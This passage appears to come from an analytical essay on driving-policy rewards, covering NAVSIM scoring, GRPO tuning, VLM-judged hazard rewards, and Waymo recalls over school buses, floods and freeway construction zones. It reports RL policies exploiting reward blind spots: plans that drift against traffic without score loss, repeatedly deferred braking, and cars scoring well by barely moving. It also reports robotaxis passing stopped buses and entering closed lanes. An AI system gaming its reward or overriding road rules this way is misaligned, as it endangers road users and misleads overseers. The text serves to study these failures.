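A reward for likely actions could also discourage emergency braking. Suppose that in a strange scene the model assigns a probability of 0.1% to a person braking hard and almost all the rest to a person driving on. Hard braking then receives a reward of $\log 0.001$, or −6.9, before weighting. With any weight above about 0.11, a single step of hard braking would receive a larger penalty than a collision.

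### A benchmark score as the reward

Many recent systems are end-to-end models, in which one network turns camera images into a planned trajectory. Some are vision-language-action models, which developers build from networks already trained on images and text. After imitation, developers often tune them by RL with a benchmark score as the reward. The usual choice is the score from NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded driving mentioned earlier:

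$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

The PDM score rates a plan for the next four seconds. $NC$ is 0 for an at-fault collision, 0.5 if the car hits a static object and 1 otherwise. $DAC$ measures whether the car stays on drivable ground, and $TTC$ and $C$ cover time to collision and comfort. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that $EP$ measures progress against a rule-based planner that has complete information about the scene.

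In the parked-car test, a car that stays still in a safe place while the reference planner moves off scores 7/12, or 0.58. A perfect plan scores 1 and an at-fault collision with another vehicle scores 0, so driving scores higher on average than staying parked if more than 58% of plans succeed. At 10 m/s, a plan covers 40 metres, so the two options score equally at less than 100 metres of driving per crash.

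Training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model proposes several plans for a scene, and each plan's score is compared with the group's average:

$$\hat A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Four plans that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 get values of +0.85, +0.57, +0.28 and −1.70. Training makes the first three more likely and the fourth, which crashes, less likely. If all four crash, all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), scores that drop to zero after any violation can make training unstable for this reason.

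### What the score cannot see

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of plans that differed in whether the car drove on the wrong side of the road. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction, but the average scores differed by only 0.00002. *SafeDrive* (2026) points out that the score also ignores traffic lights. *BLUE* (2026) notes that the score can't capture long interactions or errors that build up over time, because other vehicles replay their recorded movements.

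The comfort check is too lenient to distinguish most plans. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, only 0.14% of plans failed it. One reason is that a simulated controller follows the plan and smooths out its jerks before scoring. For one model, smoothing the plans beforehand removed at least 70% of their changes in heading but altered the average score by less than 0.01.

Zhu and colleagues then compared models before and after RL. "Extended comfort" measures whether successive plans fit together smoothly. The last two columns show how RL changed the score when the car replanned every half second and either used the controller or moved exactly as planned.

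| Model | Score before and after RL | Extended comfort before and after RL | Change with controller | Change with exact movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller version) | 0.863, 0.905 | 0.764, 0.329 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879, 0.905 | 0.813, 0.342 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.738, 0.846 | 0.604, 0.653 | +0.186 | +0.156 |

RL improved the driving of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive with one way of executing the plans but made it much worse with the other. It improved NoRD's driving with both, perhaps because the imitation-trained version of NoRD was weak enough to be easy to improve.

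Qwen-Drive failed in some scenes with exact movement. After RL, 83% of its plans included slowing down, but in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for that moment. The car kept planning to slow down later, and in some scenes it left the road. This may have happened because the score covers all four seconds of a plan, while the car follows it for only half a second before making another.

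NAVSIM's extended score adds checks for driving direction, traffic lights and lane-keeping, as well as more measures of comfort. But *Vault* (2026) explains that the score drops a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the recording. Some human mistakes therefore carry over into the score.

Tuning can still worsen qualities that the training score doesn't measure. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), an imitation model tuned with GRPO scored 24 out of 100 for extended comfort, while another imitation model, trained on more varied data and without RL, scored 87.

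### Hazard judgements from a vision-language model

The distance to a pedestrian is easier to write into a reward formula than whether the pedestrian is about to step into the road. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used models trained on images and text to assess this during training in CARLA, and the finished policy drives without these models.

One part of the reward uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. It compares an overhead view of the traffic with two fixed sentences:

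$$R_{\text{static}} = 0.5\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{clear road}) - 0.5\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{two cars collided})$$

For the other part, an object detector looks for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal. If it finds one, a larger vision-language model describes the danger in a sentence, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead, and CLIP measures how well the camera image matches that sentence. A closer match lowers the reward. Tyres and mattresses aren't on the detector's list, so they wouldn't trigger this check.

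The combined result sets a desired speed, from zero in a dangerous scene to the maximum on a clear road. At each step, the car earns up to 1 point, calculated by multiplying its scores for matching that speed, staying centred, pointing along the lane and driving steadily. A collision brings a separate large penalty.

The table gives results on ten test routes in the training town, averaged over three training runs.

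| Reward | Finished | Collisions per drive | Average collision speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sum | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 km/h |
| Fixed sentences only | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 km/h |

With 30 drives per method, the lead over the hand-written reward is only two finished drives. The lower collision speed is more impressive. Collision speed was also the lowest of the three methods tested in four unfamiliar towns, but the policy finished only 6% of its drives there, compared with 14% for another hand-written reward.

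Huang and colleagues also trained policies without any collision penalty, and hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist didn't end the drive. DriveVLM-RL averaged 476 such collisions during training, compared with 556 for a hand-written reward and 608 for fixed sentences. The hazard judgements may have helped, but the standard deviation between DriveVLM-RL's runs was 176. By the end of training, it still hit at least one of these road users in 27% of drives.

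Other tests showed how the judgements can mislead a policy. When the team ran the larger model on every image, it sometimes warned that vehicles might appear when the road was clear, and the policy finished only 30% of its drives. When the team based the reward on the judgements alone, without the speed and lane factors, the car could score well by barely moving. The team ran each of these tests only once.

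### Learning from bad examples

Recordings mostly show good driving, so *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) adds examples of what to avoid. It labels a recorded trajectory as negative if the time to collision falls below two seconds. It then generates alternatives with different speeds along the same lane and uses the one with the highest NAVSIM score as the correction.

The model first learned to correct the negative examples, then trained with a version of GRPO. Its reward combined the NAVSIM score, closeness to the corrected endpoint, and a preference term:

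$$r_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{c}\min\left(\frac{d(\tau, \tau_{\text{neg}})}{d(\tau_{\text{pos}}, \tau_{\text{neg}})},\; c\right)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two trajectories, $\tau$ is the new plan, $\tau_{\text{neg}}$ is the negative example, $\tau_{\text{pos}}$ is its correction, and $c$ caps the ratio.

The full method raised the NAVSIM score from 87.8 to 89.1. The time-to-collision score rose from 95.2 to 98.1, and progress improved slightly. On DeepAccident, a set of simulated accidents, the model's plans collided in 3.36% of cases, compared with 5.13% for the next best model.

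The labels are a weakness. They marked about 35,000 of roughly 103,000 training examples as negative, although the examples were recordings of people driving. As the section on braking showed, the same time to collision can describe very different levels of danger. The corrections also change only the car's speed, so they can't teach the car to steer around a hazard.

The preference term rewards distance from the bad example in any direction. If the bad trajectory goes 30 metres and the correction goes 20, a plan that goes 40 metres gets the same preference reward as the correction. The other two terms should penalise the longer plan, but a designer would have to check that their weights are large enough.

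### How to audit a learned reward

Before training begins, a designer can calculate the reward a written formula gives for a crash or a parked car. With a learned reward, the designer has to test the model on examples. A useful test is to add a tyre to the lane in a scene and check whether the model lowers its reward for driving on. But if the model misjudges 1 hazard in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 independent test scenes for a 95% chance of finding a mistake.

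A learned reward is easier to audit when the correct answer is available. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a vision-language model to predict the NAVSIM score, so developers can compare its predictions with the calculated score. Using the predictions as an RL reward raised a model's driving score in CARLA from 40.2 to 51.4, although the calculated score worked better. Developers can't make this comparison for judgments that no formula can check, such as whether a pedestrian looked about to cross.

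The designer needs to audit the reward model before training and again on drives from the trained policy, because training will push the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. Zhu and colleagues similarly point out that a benchmark score that works on a planner's original plans may not work on the plans it makes after RL.

A designer can also limit how much harm a bad judgement does. In DriveVLM-RL, the learned part of the reward always lies between 0 and 1 per step. With a discount of 0.99, it adds up to at most 100 points, so waiting can't lose more than that. If a crash ends the drive with a penalty of 10 million points, the best policy won't accept an extra crash risk above about 1 in 100,000 to avoid waiting. This holds however badly the vision-language model judges the scene, provided the simulation includes the danger. *SPACeR*'s reward for likely actions has no such limit,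 because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero.

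## What do failures on public roads reveal about driving objectives?

Robotaxi companies publish very little about what their policies optimise. Waymo, for example, hasn't disclosed the terms or weights of its reward. Outsiders have to infer the objectives from what the cars do, but the same mistake can come from a reward, a hand-written rule, a map, a missed detection or a wrong prediction about another driver.

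Recalls are the best public record of these mistakes. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and fix it, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. Recall reports describe what the cars did but only sometimes contain clues about why. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect, and Waymo left it blank in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. After the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, investigators published what the software had detected at each moment.

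### Moving off in front of a stopped school bus

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and other drivers must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on while its signals were still active.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in, explains why Waymo cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. Waymo's software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the path. The features predated this release and had not caused this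 behaviour before.

An invented example shows how a new prediction can change behaviour when the objective stays the same. Suppose the objective deducts 10 points for blocking a bus and 5 for passing one with its stop arm out. If $q$ is the probability that the car is blocking the bus, moving off scores higher when

$$10q > 5$$

so the car goes when $q$ is above 50%. If the old software put $q$ at 20% and the new software puts it at 70%, the car starts passing buses. The weights still matter, because with a deduction of 50 for passing the bus, the car would stay put whatever the prediction.

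After Waymo's remedy, getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for the bus. This change is the clearest public evidence of how a deployed robotaxi balances moving against waiting, but it doesn't show whether Waymo adjusted a reward, a planner's cost or a fixed order of rules.

The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 8 km/h and then continued. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. The company linked 12 traffic citations but no collisions to the behaviour.

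### Did the school-bus fix work?

By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district about software updates on 5 November. Those five alone are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some cars didn't have the update until 17 November. But Education Week (2026) reported in January that violations in Austin had continued after the December recall.

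One of the later cases had more to do with human error than with impatient driving. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person advising the car from Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

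Stopping and asking was the right response to uncertainty. What the car should do with a doubtful answer is a harder question. Suppose its cameras put the probability of active signals at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "no", the odds are

$$19 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.39$$

which is a probability of about 28%. With children getting on a bus, that is far too high to justify driving on to save a minute. A car that weighed the answer against its own evidence would have stayed put or asked again. The NTSB hasn't said how confident the software was or whether it treats such answers as final, and its investigation is still open.

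On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The update could still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and about nine months of school followed. If the update had cut the monthly rate by two-thirds, 60% of the incidents would still have come afterwards.

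But a complete fix should have done better than that, so either the old behaviour survived in some situations or the cars passed buses for other reasons, such as the assistant's mistake. NHTSA intends to find out which. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, the total number of incidents isn't public, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. But schools were closed for part of that time, and not every violation leads to a citation.

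### Slowing for a flood without stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 64 km/h speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept driving. It should have stopped before reaching the water.

The car detected the water, which rules out the simplest perception failure, but it may have underestimated the depth. Alternatively, the objective may have penalized stopping too heavily, or a rule may have required the car to slow down for water but not to stop. Waymo described the defect as affecting faster roads, where stopping is more dangerous to the traffic behind. This is equally consistent with an objective that penalizes stopping more on those roads and with a rule tied to the speed limit.

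Easing off helps little if the car then drives in anyway, because it may only lose control at a lower speed.

While working on a permanent fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes, rather than a change to the driving policy, to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads.

### Driving between the cones

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. The cars should have taken another ramp in Phoenix and stayed in the open lanes in the Bay Area.

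In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars in Phoenix didn't recognise the closures. It says the cars in the Bay Area may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

An objective could produce the wrong priority if it penalises closeness to other vehicles but has no term for crossing a line of cones. A closed lane is often empty, so if a lorry ahead brakes suddenly, driving between the cones would score as the safest option. Most of the published rewards described earlier have no term for crossing cones. If the car had failed to recognise the cones, however, even a huge penalty for crossing them would have made no difference.

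Waymo could separate the two explanations by checking whether the software had marked the lane as closed before each car entered it, but the public record doesn't include that information. The remedy doesn't show which explanation is right either, because Waymo changed several things at once. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in those zones and made it easier for remote assistants to help. Waymo sent NHTSA an earlier version of the report on 17 June, a day after it began installing the update. That version described the remedy only as software that would help the cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were inside one, along with new operating procedures.

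All the cars had the new software by 29 June, and Waymo had begun returning to freeways on 25 June.

### The California freeway ban

The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

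The eleven incidents in the autumn show that the June update was not enough. It may still have helped, even though the spring total was similar, at thirteen. Nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly in either period, and a lane can be closed for reasons other than construction.

A day after the Route 101 incident, another Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic, often so that crews can clear debris ahead. Drivers should slow down and stay behind the patrol car.

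Hogan's explanation, that the software can't always interpret a new situation, is plausible. The policy might treat a weaving patrol car as an erratic driver and pass it, which would be sensible in ordinary traffic. An objective that rewards progress would also favour passing, even if the software recognised the police car. The June remedy may not cover a traffic break, because Waymo had described the better response to emergency vehicles as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and a traffic break can happen on an open road.

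California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

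### Losing sight of a police officer

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy yet, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that led to a recall. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

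A driver who loses sight of an officer should assume that the last instruction still applies. A policy can do the same only if it retains the instruction, so this failure looks more like the partial observation problem than a bad trade between time and risk. The reward could still have contributed, for example if training never penalised the car for ignoring an officer and so gave the policy no training signal to retain instructions. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, but the public descriptions don't cover what the update changed.

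### Why the vehicle counts differ

Reports on these cases give at least five fleet sizes. Adding them up would count some cars several times, because the same car can be part of every recall.

| Action | Vehicles | Generation of driving system |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth |
| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth, if capable of driverless freeway driving |
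| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Not given in the news reports |
| Each of the two recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth |

Most of the differences probably come from a growing fleet and different definitions of which cars count. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave the June figure, 3,871, for the November recalls.

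The drop from 3,067 to 2,895 is odder, since the query is about the same recall. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives the lower number but no reason for the change. Waymo may have retired some of the older cars, but that is a guess.

### Fewer crashes on average

Waymo's crash record looks very good beside these cases. Rivers cites the company's September 2026 claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives older company figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

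Waymo's fleet passed 200 million driverless miles (about 320 million kilometres) in 2026. At the national crash rate for drivers in their fifties, that distance would include about 630 police-reported crashes, but only two or three fatal ones. The distance is therefore long enough to compare ordinary crashes, but too short to compare deaths precisely.

A fair comparison also has to cover the same kinds of roads. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. A crash rate for the whole fleet may therefore show little about how safely the cars drive on freeways, and even less about how safely they pass a closed lane.

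A robotaxi fleet can have a good average safety record and still have bad incidents. Suppose human drivers and a robotaxi fleet each cover 100 million kilometres and pass 1,000 closed lanes. The fleet is much safer on ordinary roads but enters closed lanes 50 times as often, and 1 in 100 of those entries injures someone.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes elsewhere | 200 | 40 |
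| Closed lanes entered | 1 | 50 |
| Injury crashes in closed lanes | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| All injury crashes | 200.01 | 40.5 |

The fleet still has 80% fewer injury crashes overall. Even if it never entered another closed lane, the total would fall by only about 1%. A team that judged its policy by this average would have almost no reason to work on closed lanes, and an objective that maximises average return would likewise give them very little weight.

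One could argue that only the average matters. In this example, replacing human drivers with the fleet prevents about 160 injury crashes, and banning the fleet would cause far more harm than the closed lanes do. I find this argument hard to dismiss when the choice really is between the whole fleet and human drivers.

But regulators seldom face that choice. California left Waymo's cars on city streets and removed them only from the roads where the problem occurred. The average also doesn't show who is at risk. In this example, passengers and other road users get most of the benefit, while road workers face 50 times the danger from a vehicle entering their closed lane.

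A fleet's mistakes also cluster, which human mistakes usually don't. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on another. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same set of cones. A new release can also change every car's behaviour within weeks, as the school-bus case shows, so a crash rate averaged over several years is a poor measure of the latest version's safety.

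Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents, but that is too few incidents to be reassuring. If each one independently had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions.

School buses raise a similar comparison problem. Human drivers also pass them illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before it decided on the recall. A fair comparison would require the number of violations per stopped bus encountered, for both robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets. The counts from Austin and Atlanta, where schools had recorded nine violations by January 2026, don't include how often the cars stopped correctly.

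### What happens when a company makes its cars hold back?

The August 2025 release made Waymo's cars more willing to move in front of school buses, apparently by accident. Later updates made them stay put for buses and slow down in suspected construction zones. These are the best-documented changes in how assertively the fleet drives, but the public evidence covers only one side of each tradeoff.

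For school buses, the missing figure is how often a car now blocks a bus or an ambulance because it waits too long. For construction zones, it is how often a car slows down on an open freeway because of a few stray cones. Most of these slowdowns could be needless and the setting could still be right, as with braking for doubtful objects, if entering an active zone at full speed does far more harm than slowing down needlessly. Waymo would need both figures to choose these settings well, and outsiders would need them to judge whether it had.

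Leaving the freeway altogether is the most cautious change and would protect road workers, but it could increase the total number of injuries. Hogan reports that the fleet is back to driving mainly on local roads and minor state highways. Those roads have no freeway lane closures, but they have more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. If injury crashes were three times as common per kilometre there, a diverted trip of the same length would carry three times the risk of one.
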